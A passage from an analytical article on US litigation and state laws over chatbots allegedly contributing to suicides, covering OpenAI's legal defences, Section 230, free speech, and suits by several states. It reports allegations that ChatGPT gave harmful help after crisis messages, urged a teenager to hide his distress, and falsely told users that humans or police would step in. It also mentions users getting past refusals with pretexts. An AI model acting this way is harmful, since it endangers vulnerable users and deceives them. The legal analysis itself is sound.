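OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case because the state proceeding covered the same events. It relied on the Supreme Court's 1976 Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI and the other defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that courts must defer.

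Seeborg had substantial doubt that the state case would resolve the federal one, because the two deaths raise different questions. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his explanation. A jury might find that ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging violence against her, without finding that it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm. The failure-to-warn claims also differ because they depend on what OpenAI knew or should have known about each risk, and it may have known about only one.

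The decision's reasoning could make the other families' cases harder, though it doesn't address whether OpenAI is liable. If knowledge of one risk doesn't prove knowledge of another, evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could feed delusions wouldn't prove that it knew about mixed responses, so the Raines would need evidence about the particular failure they allege.

In the other federal case, Joel Gavalas sued Google in San Jose on 4 March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. Edelson represents him, and Fortune described the suit as the first of its kind over Gemini. In the complaint, Gavalas accuses Google of failing to build in alerts for psychosis and suicidal thoughts, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*.

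Google has publicly replied that Gemini repeatedly referred Gavalas to crisis hotlines. If the logs contain those referrals, they would rebut part of that accusation, but they would also make the case more similar to Raine.

On 15 May, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't suited to product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The federal court in California now faces a question close to the one Conway faced in Florida. Its ruling wouldn't bind the state judge handling the coordinated cases, though lawyers there would cite it.

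### What remains undecided

None of these private cases appears to have reached a verdict. Some of the open questions are legal ones that a judge can decide before trial. One is whether a company can "deliberately" aid a suicide through an automated system when no employee knew about the conversation. Another is whether California law treats a harmful reply as part of a product's design when the service had already detected the risk. The Florida ruling suggests an answer to the second question, but no appeals court has reviewed it.

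Other questions depend on evidence, so a jury would normally decide them, but none appears to have done so. One is whether a chatbot is defective if it gives a crisis message and then harmful help. Another is whether repeated referrals amount to reasonable care. A jury would also decide whether a chatbot's replies were a substantial factor in the death of someone who was already suicidal, and whether a warning about long conversations would have prevented the death.

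## How companies defend themselves, including terms of use

OpenAI's answer to the Raine complaint, dated 25 November 2025, contains most of the defences that chatbot companies have used in suits over suicide. A defendant in California can lose a defence by leaving it out of its answer, so lawyers usually list every one that might help, and some of OpenAI's may never come up at trial. No judge appears to have ruled on them in the coordinated cases. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

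### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, denied all the claims and asked the court to dismiss the case. *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, an automated news summary from Particle.news, lists lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230 among their defences. Under comparative fault, people who share the blame for an injury recover less money for it. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, shields online services from liability for content that others supply.

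OpenAI's main factual argument was that ChatGPT didn't cause Adam's death. It cited his earlier suicidal thoughts, the cries for help that he said people had ignored, and his search for information about suicide from other sources, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

The company added that Adam's own conduct had caused or contributed to the harm, listing his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The Guardian drew on this passage for the headline of its report, *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* (Booth, 2025). The wording drew wide criticism, but manufacturers' lawyers often plead misuse in similar strings of near-synonyms.

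OpenAI cited its terms of use to show that Adam Raine had used ChatGPT improperly. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* highlighted three of these terms, on parental consent, self-harm and bypassing safeguards. NBC News reported that the company also relied on its limits on liability and on users' promise not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. OpenAI's FAQ page also warns users to check the output independently, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

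| Term | What OpenAI can argue | What the family can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users under 18 need a parent's consent | Adam, at 16, could use ChatGPT only with permission | OpenAI didn't check, though ChatGPT had allegedly stored his age |
| No use for suicide or self-harm | He asked for information that the rules put off limits | OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep talking to people who mention suicide |
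| No bypassing of safeguards | He gave harmless reasons for dangerous requests | He had already disclosed his intent |
| No reliance on output as the sole source of truth | He should have checked what ChatGPT told him | The case isn't mainly about false information |
| Limited liability | He used ChatGPT at his own risk | California restricts such limits when someone suffers an injury |

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management reported.

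OpenAI could use its terms of use as a contract that limits what the family recovers. Even if the terms don't bind the family, OpenAI could use them as evidence that Adam did something the company had prohibited.

### Whether the contract binds a teenager or his parents

Minors in California can make contracts, but they can cancel most of them before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If a minor dies within that period, the heirs or the estate can cancel. Adam's parents can therefore probably cancel his agreement with OpenAI, including its limits on liability.

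OpenAI could reply that nobody may keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its burdens. Some federal judges have accepted this argument from internet companies when teenagers tried to get out of one term of the contract but went on using the service. The argument fits Adam's case poorly, because his estate isn't using ChatGPT or claiming anything under the contract. The estate's main claims come from product liability and negligence law, which protect people whether or not they have a contract.

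The parental consent term may even hurt OpenAI. California courts have enforced liability releases that parents signed for their children, and the children can't cancel them later. If Adam's parents never gave permission, OpenAI has only a 16-year-old's agreement to the terms.

Matthew and Maria Raine are also suing for their own loss, and Adam couldn't sign away a claim that belonged to them. But a contract can affect relatives indirectly. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a young man had signed a release before he died in a scuba class. A California appeals court held that he couldn't give up his family's claim, but that he had accepted the risk of the organisers' negligence. The organisers therefore owed him no duty of care, so his family's claim failed.

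That reasoning is a greater threat to lawsuits by the families of adults, such as Zane Shamblin's, than to the Raines' lawsuit, because an adult can't cancel a contract on grounds of age. OpenAI would still have to show that its terms clearly covered this kind of risk. A general statement that people use a service at their own risk is much vaguer than a release that warns a diver about drowning.

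### Limits on liability for injury

The terms in force when Adam died capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the user's payments over the previous year. The extent to which a California court would enforce that cap depends on the kind of wrong the family proves.

| Kind of wrong | Can a contract remove or cap liability? |
|---|---|
| Fraud or wilful injury | No |
| Breaking a law | Generally not |
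| Gross negligence | Generally not |
| Ordinary negligence | Often, but not for services the public needs |
| Selling a defective product | Generally not |

In 2025, the California Supreme Court confirmed that a company can't use a contract to cap the damages it owes for wilful injury. The court had already held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a car dealer's contract with a buyer didn't limit the dealer's liability for a defective car.

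The terms could therefore matter most for claims of ordinary negligence. Courts have upheld waivers for gyms and other recreation because customers can easily go without these services. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the court refused to enforce a hospital's waiver, partly because patients needed the service and had no power to negotiate. Like those patients, ChatGPT users accept a standard contract without negotiation, but most could do without the service, so OpenAI has a reasonable argument for enforcing its terms, at least against adults.

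A Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration (a private alternative to court) by relying on a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15. She said the contract capped the company's liability at $100. The company denied ever asserting that limit in her case.

Terms of use are a stronger defence when the user agreed to the very thing they later complain about. In a privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff's claims failed because she had agreed to terms saying it might disclose her prompts to others, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A user can consent to data sharing, but it would be strange to read OpenAI's terms as consent to encouragement of suicide, especially since they prohibit using ChatGPT for that purpose.

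### Misuse that a company could foresee

In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. The company has to prove this. Carmakers, for example, have to design for crashes, even though nobody is supposed to crash a car, because they know some drivers will.

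OpenAI would struggle to prove that it couldn't foresee conversations about suicide. Its 2023 safety document for GPT-4 listed advice or encouragement for self-harm among the harmful content that an early version of the model could produce. The May 2024 rulebook included a sample request for suicide methods. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that the company had trained ChatGPT to continue conversations about suicide while offering helplines, because users found it jarring to be cut off.

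OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent supports the same conclusion, but the company published it six months after Adam died in April 2025. Internal counts from before his death would be stronger evidence.

OpenAI's best reply is to accept that it expected suicidal users and to define the misuse more narrowly as deception, which its terms also prohibit. It could say that it didn't expect someone to receive repeated crisis messages, give misleading reasons to get around refusals, and continue for months.

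The Raines could answer that this kind of deception was slight and predictable. People began using pretexts to get around ChatGPT's refusals soon after its launch. The family also alleges that ChatGPT indicated what kind of reason would get an answer. Adam needed no pretext to receive some of the worst alleged replies, including the advice not to confide in his mother.

The rule against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm is also hard to apply to someone who confides in it, since OpenAI instructs the model in its rulebook to help such users feel heard. Asking for a method breaks the rule more clearly. But the safeguard is supposed to protect people who ask for one, so their breach is a poor excuse for the safeguard's failure.

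In their complaint, Adam's family call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They still have to prove that the choices were unreasonable, but the misuse defence probably won't defeat the whole case. A jury might instead consider Adam's conduct when it divides the fault.

### What more than 100 crisis messages prove

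OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals helps some of its defences but undermines the misuse defence, because the company trained ChatGPT to give these referrals to users it expected to be at risk.

The referrals help OpenAI more against punitive damages, which a jury can add to punish a defendant. In California, a plaintiff seeking them must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. A company that built a crisis response seems less likely to have consciously disregarded its users' safety, even if the response didn't work well enough.

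OpenAI also has a reasonable policy argument that companies might program their chatbots to give fewer crisis messages if courts treat every one as an admission that the company recognised a danger. But the Raines object to what ChatGPT did after giving those messages. A company that removed the messages would still have foreseen the danger, and would have lost its best evidence that it took care.

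The safeguards that OpenAI added after Adam died could also be used as evidence against it. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, because that could discourage safety improvements. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't cover strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. A jury considering a design defect could therefore hear about the parental controls and safety summaries, which would help the Raines show that a safer design was feasible.

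### Causation and the duty to prevent suicide

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so someone else's earlier wrong does not count as the legal cause of the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant was liable for a suicide only if the negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse. The court allowed broader liability when the defendant had meant to cause serious distress.

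OpenAI could cite the months of conversation as evidence that Adam didn't act on an uncontrollable impulse. The families can reply that the man in *Tate* was allegedly distressed by other people's conduct, whereas ChatGPT allegedly gave information and encouragement for the suicide itself. If the risk of suicide is what makes a design dangerous, it makes little sense to treat a suicide as unrelated to that design.

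OpenAI might also argue that it had no duty to prevent Adam's death. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled that church counsellors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. That decision would help OpenAI against the allegation that it should have called someone. It would help less against the allegation that ChatGPT made things worse, because people with no duty to rescue a stranger must still avoid adding to the danger.

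OpenAI made a similar argument when a woman sued it in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It said it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to say it couldn't have known what Adam planned, because he allegedly told ChatGPT about his intention many times.

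Another reason Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a weak defence is that the law generally makes defendants responsible for harm to a vulnerable person, even if a healthier person would not have been harmed. Earlier illness could still reduce the damages if some of the losses would have happened anyway.

OpenAI's claim that people ignored Adam's cries for help is based on what he told ChatGPT, and a severely distressed person may misjudge how others have responded. If people did miss his signals, the Raines can argue that ChatGPT made that more likely by allegedly advising him to hide his distress.

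The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, seeking evidence about Adam's life, had asked his family for a list of people who attended his memorial, as well as photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this intentional harassment. In December, OpenAI said it was committed to seeking only information relevant to the case. People close to Adam could have relevant evidence about his state of mind, but that hardly explains the request for eulogies.

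### How shared fault would change the damages

A California jury can divide fault by percentage, even in a strict product liability case. For example, it could award a family $1 million for financial losses and $10 million for the loss of the love and companionship of the person who died. It could then assign 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to the person who died and 10% to someone else.

The company would owe $700,000 of the financial losses, because the family's award falls by the dead person's 30% and the company can be made to cover the other party's 10%. For the loss of companionship it would owe only its own share:

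$10,000,000 × 0.6 = $6,000,000.

The total would be $6.7 million, compared with $11 million if the company bore all the fault. Reducing the total is probably a more realistic aim for OpenAI's misuse argument than defeating the claim.

A jury would judge Adam by the care expected of a 16-year-old. A friend who missed a warning sign would usually share no fault, because friends usually have no legal duty to act. Parents do have a duty to look after their children, and the consent term might help OpenAI argue that Adam's parents should have supervised him more closely. But a company that blames grieving parents risks angering the jury, and Adam's parents could answer that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep secrets from them.

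Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a company that develops or uses AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI can't blame ChatGPT itself. Companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that other people were at fault.

### Section 230

Section 230 protects an online service from lawsuits that treat it as the publisher of information someone else provided. For example, people generally can't sue a social network over another user's post. The protection doesn't apply to information the service helped create.

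A Section 230 defence looks weak in the Raine case because ChatGPT generated the replies. Law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, rejected the defence in another suit against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*.

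OpenAI's best argument is that a language model draws on text that other people wrote and responds to what the user types. But a model can produce sentences that none of those people wrote, OpenAI shapes its output through further training, and a user who asks a question hasn't supplied the answer. The argument would be stronger if ChatGPT had only displayed a passage from someone else's website.

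Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230 protection than chatbot companies, because their users supply most of the content, but even they have failed to avoid trial in California. In October 2023 a Los Angeles judge allowed negligence claims over the design of several platforms to continue, as the same judge explained in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024). In November 2025 the companies lost again and the judge sent three cases towards trial, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025).

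Those rulings still left some platform features protected, so they don't mean a plaintiff can avoid Section 230 just by calling something a design choice. The Garcia ruling didn't address Section 230, because the companies asked for dismissal on other grounds. No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies about suicide.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The social media litigation is less helpful to the families on this question. In the October 2023 decision, the Los Angeles judge dismissed the product liability claims but kept the negligence claims. The following month, however, a federal judge in Oakland handling similar cases considered each feature separately and treated some, such as parental controls, as products.

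Older cases about publications give both sides an argument. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a reference book weren't a product, even though readers who relied on it had become seriously ill. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use more like instruments. ChatGPT conveys ideas in words, as the book did, but it can also give practical directions for a task, as the charts do.

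Google's argument about changing outputs in the Gavalas case is partly persuasive, because Gemini resembles a service in that each conversation is different. But Google designs one system for everyone, and its employees don't have to take part in the conversations. A family can challenge that shared design without claiming that every user receives the same reply.

In the Garcia case, Google also argued that it hadn't designed or run Character.AI's app, but the argument failed at that stage. Google can't use that defence for Gemini, which is its own product.

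If California's judges decide that ChatGPT isn't a product, the families could still claim negligence. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The article argues that courts should now recognise such features as products. Without product claims, however, the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, its terms might limit what some adults' families could recover, and its later safety changes would be harder to use as evidence.

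Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* advises companies that even if they lose on immunity, the plaintiff must still prove an ordinary product claim. It cites a federal court in New York that dismissed claims over social media addiction because state law required a physical injury. A similar requirement could defeat a chatbot claim over delusions but not one over a death.

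### Free speech and the Garcia ruling

Character Technologies argued in the Garcia case that the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to limit speech, protected its chatbot's output. A court order to pay damages can count as a limit on speech. The company compared the conversations to music, films and video games, whose makers have often defeated similar claims in court. It also relied on its users' right to receive speech.

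In May 2025, Judge Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", the Daily Journal reported. She thought the companies hadn't explained why words put together by a language model should count as speech.

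Conway left the question of whether the chatbot's output is speech for a later stage of the case, which settled before she had to answer it. Some accounts overstate her ruling, including a campaign group's summary titled *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

The two sides disagree about whether speech requires a speaker with something to express. Bergman, who represented families suing Character.AI, argued in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that a chatbot's output comes from statistical correlation and doesn't communicate anyone's thoughts. His argument is stronger for a single sentence that nobody planned than for a chatbot's general behaviour, which its developers deliberately shape.

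Branum, whose organisation supported a brief in the case, warned that if courts don't protect chatbots' replies, the government could restrict which viewpoints people get from them. That is a serious concern, but a court could protect a chatbot's answers about politics and still allow a family to sue over instructions for suicide.

A company wouldn't automatically win even if its chatbot's output counted as speech. In *McCollum v. CBS*, a California court relied partly on the First Amendment, finding that a musician's songs were protected because they weren't directed at producing an imminent suicide. That reasoning applies less well to a private conversation.

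*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) concerned a man who had urged people online to kill themselves. The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a state law's bans on advising and encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, and said that words alone could amount to assistance. If California's courts followed this reasoning, the Raines' allegations about practical help would be stronger than the Shamblins' allegations, which are mainly about encouragement. But the Minnesota decision concerned a criminal law and doesn't bind California's courts.

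OpenAI has now raised the First Amendment in the Florida shooting case. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, told the court that free speech can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A decision there could address the question Conway left open, although the case concerns alleged help with killing other people rather than suicide.

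## State lawsuits and new legal duties

The families have to prove that a chatbot contributed to a particular death. A state can sue over what the company told the public, which is easier to establish. Consumer protection laws forbid companies from misleading people about their products, and since June 2026 at least ten US states have used these laws to sue OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Lawmakers have also begun to set duties for conversations about suicide, but so far those duties centre on the crisis message.

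### What Florida has to prove

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Four of the ten counts in the *Complaint* rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, under which a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment. For these counts, Florida doesn't have to find a parent who believed an advertisement and then lost a child, but several of the other counts do require proof of harm.

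| Florida's claim | What the state has to show | Must it prove that ChatGPT injured people? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable consumers | No |
| Unfair practices | The conduct was unethical or substantially injured consumers | Partly |
| Unconscionable practices | Consumers had no meaningful choice and got unreasonable terms | No |
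| Misuse of children's data | OpenAI collected data from under-13s without telling parents and getting their consent | No |
| Negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn | OpenAI's carelessness or a defect in ChatGPT caused harm | Yes |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Consumers relied on false safety claims and minors came to harm | Yes |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct harmed public health or the community | Yes, but to the public at large |

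The deception claims also avoid much of the dispute over Section 230 and free speech, because OpenAI wrote its own advertising and the law doesn't protect misleading advertisements.

### The safety claims and the safeguards behind them

Florida quotes OpenAI as saying that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and that safety is "core to our mission". According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, OpenAI also told parents in LinkedIn ads that "always-on teen safety protections and additional parental controls are built into ChatGPT".

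Some of these claims are easier to challenge than others. Courts usually treat a broad boast as opinion, and a company's description of its mission is hard to prove false. The term "always-on" is more specific, and a court could compare it with tests in which safeguards worked at first and failed later.

The LinkedIn advertisement mentions parental controls, so it must date from after OpenAI announced them in the autumn of 2025. By then, OpenAI had already conceded that its safety training may degrade in long conversations, so it can argue that it disclosed the weakness. Florida can answer that a parent who sees an advertisement is unlikely to have read a company blog post about model training. The advertisement also came too late to have misled Adam Raine's parents, so his case can help Florida show what the product did but not that the advertisement deceived anyone.

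Much of Florida's evidence about weak safeguards concerns age checks. The state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has none, and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. Florida says even parents with linked accounts get alerts only in "limited situations". A teenager could avoid the controls by giving a false birth date or never linking an account. Florida could prove much of this without relying on disputed chat logs. But its complaint doesn't discuss the system OpenAI said in 2025 it was building to estimate users' ages.

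Florida's claims about conversations are less careful. The complaint cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test as evidence that a typical conversation consisted of a cursory warning followed by a detailed harmful plan. But the test used prompts on dangerous subjects, so it can't show what is typical. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT never refused to take part in Adam's discussions, but omits the crisis messages that both his parents and OpenAI describe.

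According to Radio Royal, OpenAI responded to the suit by saying its models had repeatedly encouraged people to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals. It gave the Raines the same defence. This defence works better against a claim that ChatGPT had no safeguards than against a claim that OpenAI exaggerated how well they worked.

Florida wants a court order that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. It also wants damages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The maximum penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted a whole advertising campaign, the maximum would be $10,000. If it counted each of a million users who saw the campaign, the maximum would be

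1,000,000 × $10,000 = $10 billion.

### Nine more states

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, but Kentucky had already sued the company behind Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states would adapt Kentucky's arguments to their own consumer protection laws. In late 2025, 42 attorneys general signed a letter demanding better safeguards and testing from AI companies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. In June 2026, several states served OpenAI with a subpoena about users' safety, and the company said it would respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026).

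On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they aren't eight independent assessments of the evidence. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states argue that even the age rating OpenAI claimed for its app, 12 or 13 and over, gave a false impression of safety. They also say that some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to get around.

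All eight states allege violations of consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Some add other claims, such as Montana's under its privacy law and Iowa's over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Iowa also accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or restrict minors' use, and that it cites lawsuits by parents who say ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide. Those lawsuits show what OpenAI had heard from families, but they don't prove the families' claims.

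The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Similar consumer protection suits won $942 million from Meta, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The safeguards matter more than the penalties for preventing mixed responses. A family's lawsuit usually ends in a payment, but a court order could change ChatGPT for every user in the state, and OpenAI might find it simpler to change it everywhere.

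OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger guardrails and parental controls. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The admission that no system is perfect is reasonable, but it leaves open whether OpenAI's advertising to parents was equally frank.

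Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Unlike a wrongful-death case, a deception claim can proceed without one.

The state alleges that teenagers can easily bypass the stronger protections in ChatGPT for Teens. It also says the service didn't alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI has said it sends alerts in response to signs of acute distress, which a single question might not show. A missed alert after a user stated a plan to harm themselves would be much better evidence that OpenAI had misled parents.

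California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November, but the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a cyberattack by AI agents.

### What California and New York require

Deception law penalizes companies for claiming more than their products deliver. It doesn't specify how a chatbot must respond to a suicidal user, and a company could comply by promising less. New York and California were among the first states to regulate those responses directly. California passed its law, SB 243, in October 2025, and New York's took effect a few weeks later.

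| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Services covered | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship | AI companions designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship |
| Required protocol | Prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including by referring the user to crisis services |
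| Public information | Publish the protocol, and report to the state each year from July 2027 | No similar duty |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day |

Both laws clearly cover a service like Character.AI. It is less certain that they cover ChatGPT and Gemini, which people use for practical tasks as well as personal conversations. California's law probably covers ChatGPT, because its definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of and its exemption for business and productivity tools applies only to bots with no other use. New York's definition depends on what the operator designed the system to do, and it requires several features together, including unprompted questions about the user's emotions. OpenAI would therefore have a stronger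 argument that New York's law doesn't cover a general assistant.

In their annual reports to California, companies must state how many crisis referrals they made and describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. But companies don't have to report how often a harmful answer followed a referral, so the count will have the same weakness as OpenAI's figure in the Raine case.

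The users in the 2025 lawsuits against OpenAI died before either law took effect, so the laws probably won't decide those cases. In later cases, a family could sue under SB 243 itself or argue that breaking it was negligence per se, as the families suing OpenAI already argue about California's ban on aiding suicide.

Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that also require a protocol for suicidal users. Both laws are due to take effect in January 2027, which helps explain why Oregon's suit relies on an older consumer protection law.

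### Federal bills and the FTC inquiry

Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law on chatbots and suicide. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it would also allow fines of up to $100,000 for offering a chatbot with reckless disregard for the fact that it encourages suicide. This provision covers harmful replies directly, and a company couldn't excuse them by also showing a crisis message. Prosecutors would still have to show what the company knew or ignored, which is also the difficult part of the families' claim about aiding suicide. Another Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products, which would settle one of the main disputes in the families' cases.

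The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children. The orders are part of an industry study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The companies' answers about monitoring after release could include figures that outsiders lack, such as how often harmful replies reach users who have disclosed suicidal thoughts. The commission doesn't appear to have published any findings.

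In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, Bloomberg Government reported.

### Whether a required crisis message would have helped

A duty to show a crisis message would have made the clearest difference for Sewell Setzer, whose mother says he never saw one. It might also have helped Zane Shamblin, who allegedly received one only after hours of writing about his plans. Nobody can know whether either would have called a crisis line.

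A referral requirement would have changed much less for Adam Raine, who had already received many referrals. The same is true of Jonathan Gavalas if Google's account is right. A company could meet the requirement in every exchange while its chatbot still gave the harmful answer.

SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, not just a referral. A family could argue that a protocol that repeatedly lets dangerous answers through doesn't meet this requirement. The company would reply that the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to guarantee the result. The family's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a protocol that only added a hotline number would not prevent any of that content. But the wording also allows the company's reading, and no court appears to have decided which is correct.

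### A duty that covers the whole conversation

A stronger rule would require the service, once a user disclosed suicidal intent, to withhold information that could help the user act on it, even if a later request sounded harmless or came with an innocent reason. The duty would carry over into new chats. The chatbot could keep talking with the user, so the rule would be compatible with the clinical case against flat refusals.

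Such a rule needs a time limit. Someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts at 16 shouldn't still get restricted answers to medical questions at 30. But a limit that is too short would miss a case like Adam's, which developed over months.

It also conflicts with another of the states' demands. Florida objects to ChatGPT's memory feature and to the amount of sensitive information OpenAI collects, but a chatbot can't connect a disclosure in March with a question in April unless the service keeps some record of the disclosure. A law could reduce the conflict by letting the company keep a short safety note but forbidding its use for advertising or training.

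Lawmakers would then have to decide how much failure to tolerate. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred children's access to companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it could amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can promise that a language model will never write a bad reply.

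A limit on measured failures would be more workable. Independent testers could run long conversations in which a simulated user states an intention to die and later asks for dangerous information, then count the conversations with at least one harmful reply. If 3,000 conversations produced none, the testers could be 95% confident that the true rate in such conversations was below about 0.1%. That is a demanding test, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,350 harmful conversations a week if 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of planning or intent and each has one conversation like those in the test. Regulators would therefore also need regular audits of real conversations, like the one clinicians carried out for Ash, with harmful replies included in the count.

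As part of a broader duty, a chatbot shouldn't tell a suicidal user that a person is taking over or that the police will come unless the service has arranged it. This requirement would cost little and need no stored data. The Shamblin and Enneking families both allege false promises of this kind. Florida cites the promise to Joshua Enneking as an example of danger but doesn't list it among OpenAI's deceptive statements, though it may be the clearest case of a user relying on a false claim about the service.
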